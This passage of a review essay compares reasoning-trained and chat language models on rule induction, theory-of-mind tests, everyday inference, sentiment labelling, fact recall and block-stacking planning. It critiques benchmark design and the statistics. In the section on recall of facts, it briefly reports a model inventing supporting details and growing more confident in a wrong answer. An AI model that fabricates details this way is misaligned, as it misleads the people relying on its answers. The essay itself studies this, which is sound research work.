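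Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On the chess rule just described, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning-trained models paired with them scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues report that chat models did better on special rules in all four games. The chess gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and each special rule appeared in 150 of the 225 transcripts. The dice and blackjack results are less certain because there were only 18 cases per rule.

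Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, had found a related problem in tests of 16 models. Asking a model to reason step by step often improves its answers, but it did not bring the usual benefit when the models had to infer a pattern from examples. This result concerns prompting, though, and a model trained to reason may use the extra steps better.

### Problems with the comparison

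Jin and colleagues matched models by developer, but not by size. The model they called "DeepSeek-R1" was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They also compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba's flagship chat model at the time, and Grok 3 Mini with Grok 2. Small reasoning-trained models also did worse than chat models in *FALSIFYBENCH*, so these three results could reflect size more than thinking.

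The fourth pair, o3 and GPT-4o, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, but o3 scores much higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 and still did worse on the special rules.

GPT-4o also judged, by a majority of three votes, whether each stated rule matched the true one. To check its judgments, three people who did not know its verdicts marked 100 rules written by o3. Their majority agreed with GPT-4o on all 100, of which 60 were correct and 40 incorrect, so GPT-4o probably did not mark o3 down unfairly. It may still have been too generous to its own answers, which the check did not include.

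A bigger problem is that the chess transcripts record only where a piece starts and where it lands, so different rules can describe the same move. In one example from the preprint *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, the true rule was to move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and the piece went from c3 to f4. The model answered that the piece moves in a straight line and then one square vertically, which the researchers marked as wrong. But moving three squares across and one up also leads from c3 to f4, as does moving two across and one diagonally. The researchers describe the model's thinking as accurate, but it traced a path to g4 instead of f4.

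Other moves would separate those two rules, but the transcripts guaranteed only three appearances per piece, so a model might never have seen such a move. The prompt's request for "the rule that best explains the episode" may also have misled the models, because a chess episode contained eight rules. My guess is that a model that reasons for longer might also search longer for one formula covering every move, which would explain some of the stranger answers.

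### Does more reasoning have to make errors worse?

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why reasoning can hurt. In their account, the model repeatedly asks itself a question, answers it and adjusts its belief. Its error after step k is

e_k = (1 − γα) e_(k−1) − γε_k

Here e is the difference between the model's belief and the right answer. The number α measures how useful the question was, from 1 for a perfect question through 0 for an irrelevant one to negative values for a misleading one. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model moves its belief in response to new evidence, and ε is random error in its answer. (Deriving the equation from their definitions gives a plus sign before the last term, but this changes nothing because the random error is equally likely to be positive or negative.)

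Suppose the error starts at 10, with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8. Without random error, each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so it shrinks to 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2. A random error of 2 on the first step would make the result 5 instead of 6, and one of −2 would make it 7. If α is 0, the model learns nothing and its error stays around 10. If α is −0.5, each step multiplies the error by 1.25, so it grows to 12.5, then 15.6, then about 19.5.

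This much is plausible, since a model that keeps asking misleading questions will move further from the truth. But Jin and colleagues did not estimate α from the games, so we can't use the equation to determine whether the models' questions were misleading.

They also claim to prove that the expected error always follows a U-shape, falling up to some best number of steps and rising afterwards. With constant γ, the expected squared error after N steps is

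b₀ρ^(2N) + σ²γ²(1 − ρ^(2N)) / (1 − ρ²) + Δ(N), where ρ = 1 − γα

and α now stands for the average quality of the questions. The first term is what remains of the starting error, whose square is b₀. The second is accumulated random error, with variance σ² at each step. The third, Δ, is extra error that arises because some questions are better than others.

The first two terms alone can't produce a U-shape. If γ and α are the same as before, b₀ = 100 and σ² = 4, each step multiplies the squared error by 0.36 and adds 1, so it falls from 100 to 37, 14.3, 6.2, 3.2, 2.2 and 1.8, and settles at about 1.56. If it started below 1.56, it would rise steadily to that level.

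The preprint's appendix nevertheless gives a formula for the best number of steps when Δ is zero. For these values the formula gives five, but a sixth step lowers the error from 2.2 to 1.8. The proof wrongly assumes that random error from earlier steps never shrinks, so the total grows without limit. In the equation for e_k, each new step shrinks all the error left from earlier steps, including the random part.

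With constant γ, the U-shape depends entirely on Δ, which the theorem assumes never decreases. But calculating Δ from the same equation doesn't support a U-shape either. If α varies independently from step to step with a variance of 0.1, the multiplier rises from 0.36 to 0.385 and the final level from 1.56 to 1.63, but the error still falls the whole way. A U-shape is possible if the model gives later evidence more weight than earlier evidence, but it isn't inevitable. Long thinking may well do harm in practice, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

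### How the reasoning went wrong

Jin and colleagues distinguish three types of failure. In a breakdown error, the model works on the wrong questions. In a solving error, it works on a sensible question but answers it badly. In a summary error, it reasons for too long or too briefly, or gives a different rule from the one it found. Two annotators sorted the failures of the small R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini. Solving errors made up roughly 80% or more of the failures in every game, breakdown errors 3% to 14%, and summary errors 1% to 8%.

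The most common solving error, at 40% to 61% of all failures, was using arithmetic where it did not belong. In one chess example, the rule was to move straight and then two squares vertically. The model calculated that a move from b1 to i3 covered a distance of 7.28 and concluded that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about 8, even though it had already noted a longer move, of 2 squares by 11, that contradicted this conclusion.

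In other solving errors, the models overgeneralized from a few cases or invented a rule without any support. GPT-5.2-Chat did something similar in *FALSIFYBENCH* when it began counting letters. But the annotators sorted only the failures of reasoning-trained models, so chat models may make the same mistakes.

The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning with three changes to the prompt. They gave the models a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing rules and checking them, added an example of reasoning without arithmetic, and capped the output at 1,000 tokens. With these changes, accuracy on the first three special rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%. In most games the reasoning-trained models overtook the chat models, which apparently had no such help.

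So these models could infer many of the rules they had missed. It is less clear why the new prompts helped. The template lists "a prime number sequence" among the patterns to look for, and several of the hidden rules are close to that. The three dice rules that the models got better at inferring were all about numbers: a prime total, three prime dice, and alternating odd and even dice. Advice to avoid arithmetic can hardly have helped with those. The hints and the instruction to check each rule are more likely causes.

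### Rules that the examples do determine

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives models enough examples to identify the rule. Each example is a string of letters before and after rewriting. One rule might be "change b to a when it comes straight after ba". There are 15 strings of up to three letters made from a and b, counting the empty string, and this rule changes only one of them, turning bab into baa. Those 15 examples are still enough to identify the rule if the solver knows what type of rule to look for and how many letters it can involve, and the models are told both. A program marks their answers, so no judge has to interpret the wording.

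One of the harder settings had a four-letter alphabet and three rules to find, each involving up to four letters. The researchers count about 2.8 million possibilities. The four chat models recovered between 3% and 23% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of rule. Of the reasoning-trained models, o1-mini recovered 27% to 43% and o3-mini 63% to 73%.

None of these reasoning models shares a base model with one of the chat models, so training and size could both contribute to the difference in results. Size made little difference among the chat models, however. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Hua and colleagues also prompted every model to reason step by step, so the chat models could work the problem out in writing.

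Even o3-mini found a complete solution, meaning rules that reproduced all the examples, in only 10% to 30% of problems, and no other model found any. (Each figure comes from ten problems, so 10% means one success.) On problems with five letters, five rules and up to five letters per rule, o3-mini recovered only 10% to 20% of the rules. Giving models more examples than they needed made complete solutions rarer, although extra examples can only rule out wrong answers. The models evidently had trouble using all the evidence they were given.

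Sometimes several explanations fit and the task is to find the simplest. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, test this with a set of puzzles called InAbHyD. A model gets an incomplete hierarchy of categories and some observations, and must propose the missing facts. The categories have made-up names such as "wumpus" so that the model can't rely on facts about real animals.

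An answer's quality score compares how much work its hypotheses do with how much those in the simplest answer do:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer

Their example uses real animals. The simplest answer has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Explaining the observations uses each hypothesis three times, so the average is 3. Another answer keeps the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds "all cats are hairy". Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, so the average is 2. This answer also explains every observation, but its quality is 2 divided by 3, or 0.67. An answer that leaves an observation unexplained scores 0.

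Two reasoning-trained models, o3 and GPT-5.4, did better than the chat model Llama 3 70B at every size of hierarchy. In small hierarchies they explained nearly all the observations but found the simplest explanation less often, and they fell further short as the hierarchies grew. The comparison again involves unrelated models. When Sun and Saparov asked for several hypotheses and went from one level of categories to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model tested except GPT-4o, a chat model.

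### Finding a rule and applying it

An ARC score depends on both finding a rule and applying it to a new grid. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) separates the two by telling models the rule. The benchmark has 40 original puzzles drawn in black and white. The puzzles come with no explanation, so the solver must work out which drawings are examples, which contain the message to decode, and how to decode it. Each model has 60 minutes, can write and run code, and gets no feedback before submitting its one answer.

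The best result, by GPT-6 Astra at max effort, was 26.7%. Ten of the puzzles are mainly about inducing a rule, and the eight models tested solved these in only 5 of 870 attempts. In some of those five, the model guessed a word that suited the theme without finding the rule.

More effort helped GPT-6 Astra much more on spatial puzzles than on rule-induction puzzles. Its score on spatial puzzles, such as folding a marked shape into a cube, rose from 20% at low effort to 80% at max. The drawings in those puzzles usually make clear what to do. On rule-induction puzzles, it scored 0% at low effort, 3.3% at the three middle settings (one success in 30 attempts) and 0% at max. Scores this close to zero could hide a small improvement, but there was clearly no large one.

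The researchers then gave three OpenAI models hints on ten of the puzzles. A hint that stated the rule raised overall accuracy from 12.2% to 51.1%, and accuracy on rule-induction puzzles from 0% to 85.2%. A hint that described how to represent the puzzle, but not its rule, raised accuracy on rule-induction puzzles only to 3.7%, so the extra text did not produce the larger gain.

The 85.2% is 23 successes in 27 attempts, because only three of the ten puzzles were about rule induction. The smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, had just five successes across all ten puzzles with this hint, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol must have solved all three rule-induction puzzles on every attempt. On those puzzles, these two models' only difficulty was therefore finding the rule, and they could evidently see the drawings well enough to use it. On logic puzzles, by contrast, accuracy was only 22.2% even with the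 rule stated.

When Hong and colleagues read failed attempts, they found that models often settled on a rule that explained some of the examples and did not check it against the rest. In successful attempts, the models wrote down several candidate rules and tested them against every example. Models that ran out of time had usually searched through generic rules or combinations without using the drawings to narrow the search.

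### What could reconcile the results

Model size explains part of the disagreement, but not o3's loss to GPT-4o. Another explanation is that long thinking helps most when a model can check its guesses thoroughly. In an ARC puzzle or a string-rewriting problem, the model can apply a candidate rule to every example and see exactly where it fails, so more thinking lets it test more candidates. With only three chess moves per piece, many rules may fit all the examples, and a model that keeps searching may replace a simple rule with a more elaborate one. GPT-4o's quicker answer could then be closer to the intended rule.

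This fits the arithmetic errors only partly, because the model could have checked the rule about distance and found that it failed. Some reasoning-trained models evidently skip such checks even when they can make them, which would also explain why a template that required them helped.

How the task is presented also matters. ARC puzzles always label the inputs and outputs, and developers can train models on hundreds of public puzzles in the same format. In *Visual Cipher Bench*, the model must also work out what counts as an example. This may be why Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but solved none of the rule-induction puzzles at any effort setting. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that a high score on abstract puzzles doesn't prove that a model has found the intended rule.

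A better version of the chess test would show o3 and GPT-4o enough moves to exclude the alternative rules, then score them on predicting which new moves are legal. If o3 still did worse than GPT-4o, neither ambiguous examples nor a lenient judge could be the reason.

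## What do comparisons within one model family show?

Comparisons between sibling models, or within one model with thinking on and off, avoid most of the differences between models such as o3 and GPT-4o. In these comparisons, thinking helps most on problems whose steps build on one another, such as mathematics or keeping track of what several people know. It helps little with recalling facts, and it sometimes lowers scores on quick judgements and on tasks with examples in the prompt. Some of these losses probably come from how researchers ran the tests. Hardly any of the tests involve finding a hidden rule, so the results are only indirect evidence about induction.

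Switching thinking off doesn't always remove it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models that can run with thinking on or off. Reinforcement learning with thinking off raised their accuracy in that mode, but largely because thinking behaviour leaked into it. Comparing the two modes of a model trained this way would understate what thinking contributes.

### Keeping track of what people believe

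Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three multiple-choice tests of it. In HiToM, people enter and leave a room and move an object. Suppose Sophia puts a pepper in a bottle and leaves, and then Lily moves it to a pantry. Answering where the pepper is requires no theory of mind, but answering where Sophia thinks it is requires one level of belief. The hardest questions require four levels. ToMATO asks what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, and ToMBench covers a wide range of social situations.

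Three of the pairings hold the base model fixed:

| Models | HiToM, chat → thinking | ToMATO, chat → thinking | ToMBench, chat → thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Thinking lowered the score in every pair on ToMATO and raised it in every pair on ToMBench. GPT-4o also beat o3 and o4-mini on ToMATO, though it beat o3 by only half a point.

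On HiToM, the thinking models may have lost many points because they reached the output limit before giving an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English text at about four characters per token. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters in length, and they are most common on the questions with the most levels of belief. At four levels, R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 60.8%, although both scored about 98% on questions about where the object really was.

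Gong and colleagues explain the pattern differently. In their view, long thinking leads a model away from a correct first impression, because a guess about someone's beliefs is harder to check than a step in a proof. They also found that o3's score on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. The drop fits their explanation, but an output limit could also explain it if one applied to o3.

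Two other experiments by Gong and colleagues suggest that thinking itself is useful on HiToM. In one, they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at a set length and made it answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens it scored 70.6%, compared with 55.8% with thinking off. They tried several limits on the same questions, so this best score is slightly inflated. In the other, they removed the answer options (a question can have fifteen). Qwen3-8B then scored 62.9% with thinking and 51.0% without, whereas with the options it had scored lower with thinking than without. Gong and colleagues found that thinking models often worked backwards from the options, looking for reasons to pick one. Removing the options could have helped by preventing this or by saving the tokens used to go through a long list, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

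On ToMATO, cutting their thinking short only brought the models back to about their scores without thinking. Qwen3-32B reached 72.8% with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B reached 70.0% when the researchers stopped its thinking as it was about to write "wait" for the third time. Neither beat its own score with thinking off, so thinking seems to add nothing on ToMATO even when it is cut short.

The HiToM differences in the table are too large to be chance, since the published counts imply 1,200 questions. Smaller differences are less certain. On the 240 deepest questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking, and 39 only without. The ten-question lead for thinking could easily be luck, but the 88 questions solved in only one mode show that the two modes often succeed on different questions.

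### Does a conclusion follow?

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested a much shorter kind of inference. They showed models a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the second follows from the first. Their 200 items cover ten patterns of inference, 20 items for each. Everyday judgement matches textbook logic on four of the patterns, and they chose the other six because it does not.

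One of those six goes from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". In standard logic this is valid, because any statement implies that it or something else is true. Most people would reject it because the conclusion sounds like permission to burn the bottle. People also accept some inferences that are not valid in the standard logic of permission, such as concluding from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake.

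The study includes two pairs of models from the same family: the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think and Instruct, and a thinking and a chat version of Qwen3. Ozeki and colleagues at one point list the thinking Qwen3 model at 80 billion parameters and the chat model at 30 billion. The 80 billion figure appears to be a slip, because they list the thinking model at 30 billion in their results and sample outputs. They asked the chat models to reason step by step before answering.

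On the four patterns where logic and everyday judgement agree, all four models scored between 95% and 100%. The table gives the share of answers that matched everyday judgement on the other six patterns, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Valid in logic, odd in everyday use (40 items) | Accepted in everyday use, invalid in logic (80 items) | All 120 items, when told to judge by everyday sense |
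|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 42.5% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 22.5% | 34.6% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 chat | 66.7% | 55.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 thinking | 2.5% | 40.0% | 75.6% |

Without that instruction, both thinking models followed textbook logic more often than their non-thinking counterparts. "Does B follow from A?" can be read as a question about formal logic or about everyday sense. Telling the models to judge by everyday sense reversed the order for Olmo and cut the gap for Qwen3 from 32 points to 5. When told to use strict formal logic, all four models gave the formal answer at least 92% of the time. Each model could apply either standard, so the original difference was in how they understood the question rather than in how well they reasoned.

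The scores varied by no more than about four points between runs, but that understates the uncertainty. The 120 disputed items come from six patterns, and different patterns could change the size of the gap. The everyday labels are also based on the logic and linguistics literature rather than a large survey of what people accept.

A similar shift could affect induction. When several rules fit the examples, as in the chess transcripts Jin and colleagues used, a model has to select the one the questioner probably means. Reasoning training may change which rule a model selects without making it worse at inferring rules. Nobody has tested this on o3 and GPT-4o.

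### Examples in the prompt

Zheng and colleagues found that models inferring a pattern from examples did worse when asked to reason step by step than when they answered directly. Two studies of thinking models also found that they performed worse when the prompt contained examples, but distraction from a pattern probably wasn't the cause.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested exact operations on text, such as counting the letters in a string or deciding whether it is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards). The prompt stated the task and gave zero, one or four solved examples. Qwen3.6-27B judged 800 strings, half of them palindromes, in both modes:

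| Examples in prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped the model until the researchers added examples. With four examples, thinking made it less accurate, and the loss is far too consistent to be chance. The reported figures imply that the model got 55 strings right only without thinking and two only with it.

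Errors of format can't explain this, because every answer from Qwen3.6-27B was readable. Distraction from the pattern can't explain it either, because the prompt stated the rule and the model had nothing to infer. With four examples and thinking on, the model missed 91 of the 400 palindromes but never accepted a string that wasn't one. Miscopying one letter would have this effect, because it makes a palindrome look like an ordinary string but rarely does the reverse. The examples may have made the model less accurate by showing answers without working, which would have encouraged it to think less carefully. Comparing the length of its thinking with and without examples would be a simple check.

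Formatting errors do explain a similar drop in DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning. Its score on palindromes fell from 95.0% without examples to 85.0% with four, but 14.8% of the requests with four examples failed to return a usable answer. Almost all the answers it did return were correct.

Larni and colleagues also report that thinking made no difference to Google's Gemma4-31B, but the model may not have been thinking at all. With four examples, its scores in the two modes were identical to the last decimal on four of the six tasks, and the log shows zero thinking tokens. The log may be unreliable, though, because it also shows zero for GPT-OSS-20B on several tasks, and that model ran with thinking on. Until someone repeats the test, the Gemma result is weak evidence either way.

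In the other study, *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), models labelled the sentiment of short texts. Thinking helped when the labels were fine-grained emotions, raising the score in 12 of 14 comparisons with no examples in the prompt. On IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews, which have simpler labels, thinking models did worse on average. These averages cover 12 pairs of models, each tested with seven different numbers of examples. Seven pairs compare the same model with thinking on and off, and the other five compare a model with a version of it trained on another model's reasoning.

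The average loss on Amazon reviews was fairly consistent, at 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 2.2. On IMDB it was 4.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.3, so some pairs probably showed no loss. IMDB scores also varied widely within each group. The models without thinking averaged 91.5 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20.8, which is possible only if a few runs scored very low. Those runs may have failed because of how the answers were formatted, not because the judgements were wrong.

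### Recall of facts

A model has little to reason from when a question has a one-step answer that can't be worked out, such as an obscure person's birthday. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning-trained models factual questions without letting them look anything up. They varied how long each model thought and told most of the models to answer only when sure.

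More thinking rarely made a model more accurate. o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. The clearest gains came on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B improved there by 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but no further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 also improved when its limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because it often couldn't finish its reasoning under the lower limit.

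Several models gave more wrong answers as they thought for longer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the share of questions that GPT-OSS-20B got wrong rose by 25 percentage points. The model had declined to answer 95% of these newly missed questions at low effort. Zhao and colleagues read some of its thinking and found that it tentatively proposed an answer, invented supporting details, and grew more confident. Longer thinking reduced Grok 3 Mini's errors, but 93% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became refusals rather than correct answers.

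Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect small gains from thinking. A model that can't look anything up has only the question and what training stored in its weights. Thinking processes that information but adds none, so it can't reveal a birthday if the weights contain nothing about it. This argument puts a limit on accuracy but doesn't show that models have reached it, so thinking could still help a model retrieve something it has stored but fails to recall at once. They acknowledge that thinking can be better than no thinking on these questions, but their main result is that the benefit soon levels off.

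### What thinking models do more often

Thinking models write things that look like careful reasoning, such as "wait, that's not correct" or "suppose instead that", but these habits may not explain their higher scores. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 answers from 15 small open models, about half of them thinking models, on six tests. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each answer showed. Three were much more frequent in thinking models on every test: correcting an earlier step, considering alternative hypotheses, and expressing uncertainty.

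To find out whether a behaviour goes with correct answers, they calculated its "lift":

lift = share correct when the behaviour is present − share correct when it is absent

On the text-only tests, 71.3% of answers with self-correction were right, compared with 58.9% of those without, a difference of 12.4 points. Accuracy was 1.0 point higher in answers that considered alternatives than in those that didn't, and 13.9 points lower in answers that expressed uncertainty. The largest differences were for using the right domain knowledge and for matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning, each with accuracy about 80 points higher. Neither behavior was consistently more common in thinking models.

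Those two very high figures need caution, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it marked the behaviours. It marked confidence as well matched in 84.7% of right answers and only 0.6% of wrong ones, so the label does little more than show that the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. This is only weak reassurance, because GPT-4o also classified which answers were lucky guesses.

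Low lifts are a problem for any explanation based on frequency alone. The text-only tests show this most clearly:

| Test | Answers with self-correction, chat → thinking | Accuracy, chat → thinking | Accuracy after at least one error, chat → thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 12.5% → 54.6% | 74.3% → 81.4% | 17.8% → 40.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 7.1% → 44.5% | 51.5% → 51.4% | 6.3% → 16.8% |
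| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 3.3% → 21.5% | 58.4% → 54.1% | 24.5% → 11.1% |

Self-correction became about six times as common on both MMLU-Pro and LogiQA2, yet accuracy stayed the same on one and fell on the other. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that LogiQA2 rewards quickly recognising the form of an argument. The chat models took more shortcuts there, and the shortcuts often worked. (Each figure pools four models of each kind, and not all of them are siblings.)

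If lift measured only cause and effect, the expected gain from a behaviour would be its lift multiplied by the rise in its frequency. On MATH-500, considering alternatives became 30 points more common, so it would account for about 0.3 points of the 7-point gain. Self-correction became 42 points more common and would account for about 5 points. Self-correction therefore remains a serious candidate explanation in mathematics, although the same calculation wrongly predicts a gain on the other two tests.

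Lift can mislead because models express more doubt and correct themselves more often on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had thinking and chat versions of Qwen3-4B each answer 250 MATH-500 problems eight times, then compared each model's answers to the same problem. The thinking model's answers were right 26.7 percentage points more often with self-correction than without it (95% interval 20.3 to 33.4). For the chat model, the difference was 7.8 points (3.5 to 12.1). Considering alternatives made little difference to accuracy for either model, and expressing uncertainty made no difference for the thinking model.

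Thinking models may therefore be better at correcting themselves, as well as doing it more often. The last column of the table fits this, since on MATH-500 they reached the right answer after making an error more than twice as often. But an attempt that was already going well may be easier to correct, so even the comparison on the same problem doesn't prove that self-correction caused the success.

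The benefit also seems to depend on model size. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the two-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3-VL beat the chat version by 18.3 points. At 32 billion parameters the lead was 1.7 points, although the thinking model still corrected itself in 61% of answers and the chat model in 11%.

A prompting experiment gives more direct evidence that adding a behaviour isn't enough. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Telling it to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right domain knowledge and notice missing information raised the original scores to 90.6% and 62.0%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, neither prompt made a clear difference. Each prompt changed several things at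 once, so the gains can't be credited to any one change.

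## Does thinking before acting improve planning?

Thinking usually improves planning, often by a wide margin. Reasoning-trained models solve many planning problems that chat models almost never solve, and comparisons within model families also favour thinking on problems of medium difficulty. But thinking seems to help with only some parts of planning, and it can take more time than it is worth when a program checks every plan and the model can try again.

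### What a planning problem is

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top of it. This plan works:

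| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Hand empty, nothing on C | Hand holds C, nothing on A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Hand holds C | C on table, hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand empty, nothing on B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Put B on C | Hand holds B, nothing on C | B on C, hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand empty, nothing on A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Put A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B, hand empty |

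A short program can check the plan. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true, looks up each action's preconditions, and rejects the plan if one is missing. Otherwise it updates the list with the action's effects, and at the end it compares the list with the goal. This avoids a weakness of several induction tests, where someone had to interpret the wording of an answer. The hard part for the planner is looking ahead. After step 2, it could put A on B immediately, which would achieve half of the goal, but it would then have to take A off again before moving B onto C.

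In planning problems the solver already knows the rules, unlike in induction, but induction also involves planning when the player chooses its own tests. In a rule-discovery game, the state is the set of rules that still fit the answers, each test is an action, and the goal is to have only one rule left. The player can't know the effect of a test beforehand, as it can when moving a block, so a good plan has to be useful whatever the answer is.

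### The first results on PlanBench

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, reported that even GPT-4 did poorly on most of its block-stacking tests. In 2024, chat models still failed many of the simplest problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all of them. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave both kinds of model 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. They also disguised the same problems in two ways, replacing the terms with a fixed set of new names in one version and with random strings in the other.

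| Version of the 600 problems | Best chat model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Fixed new names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

Renaming doesn't change which plans are correct, so a model that uses only the stated rules should do equally well on all three versions. The chat models had probably relied on text about stacking blocks in their training data. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 a key to translate the new names back, it solved only 10%. o1-preview also did better with familiar names, but it depended on them much less. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study of o1, reports a similar pattern in a second domain with more choices at each step. There o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

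These models were unrelated, so differences other than thinking could explain part of the gap. The smaller o1-mini scored 56.6% on the ordinary problems, below Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 62.6%. o1-preview was also unreliable. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Its thinking stopped getting longer as these problems got longer, so OpenAI may have capped it, which could have lowered its score. When Valmeekam and colleagues set 100 impossible goals, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans, all necessarily wrong, for another 54.

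o1-preview was also expensive, at $42 per hundred problems compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. It took about 40 seconds per problem, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a better-controlled study from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with its counterpart V3. It used four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, two groups of checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens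 per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On the largest, every model failed, though the thinking models began failing at slightly larger sizes. As the puzzles approached those sizes, the thinking models began to think less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. With 25 attempts per size, one success changes a score by four percentage points, so the small leads on the easy puzzles may be due to chance.

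The collapse on large puzzles attracted the most criticism. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, points out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people have no solution. A model that correctly answered that these puzzles were impossible would have scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, makes the same criticism.

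Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long to write out. Moving n disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write. An answer for 12 disks therefore needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but one for 13 disks needs about 82,000. Models also sometimes stopped early, with a note that the pattern continues and that listing every move would make the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several reasoning-trained models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

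In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusions. Models failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40, so a limit of 64,000 tokens can't explain these failures. Standard programs for solving these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model can write one without planning.

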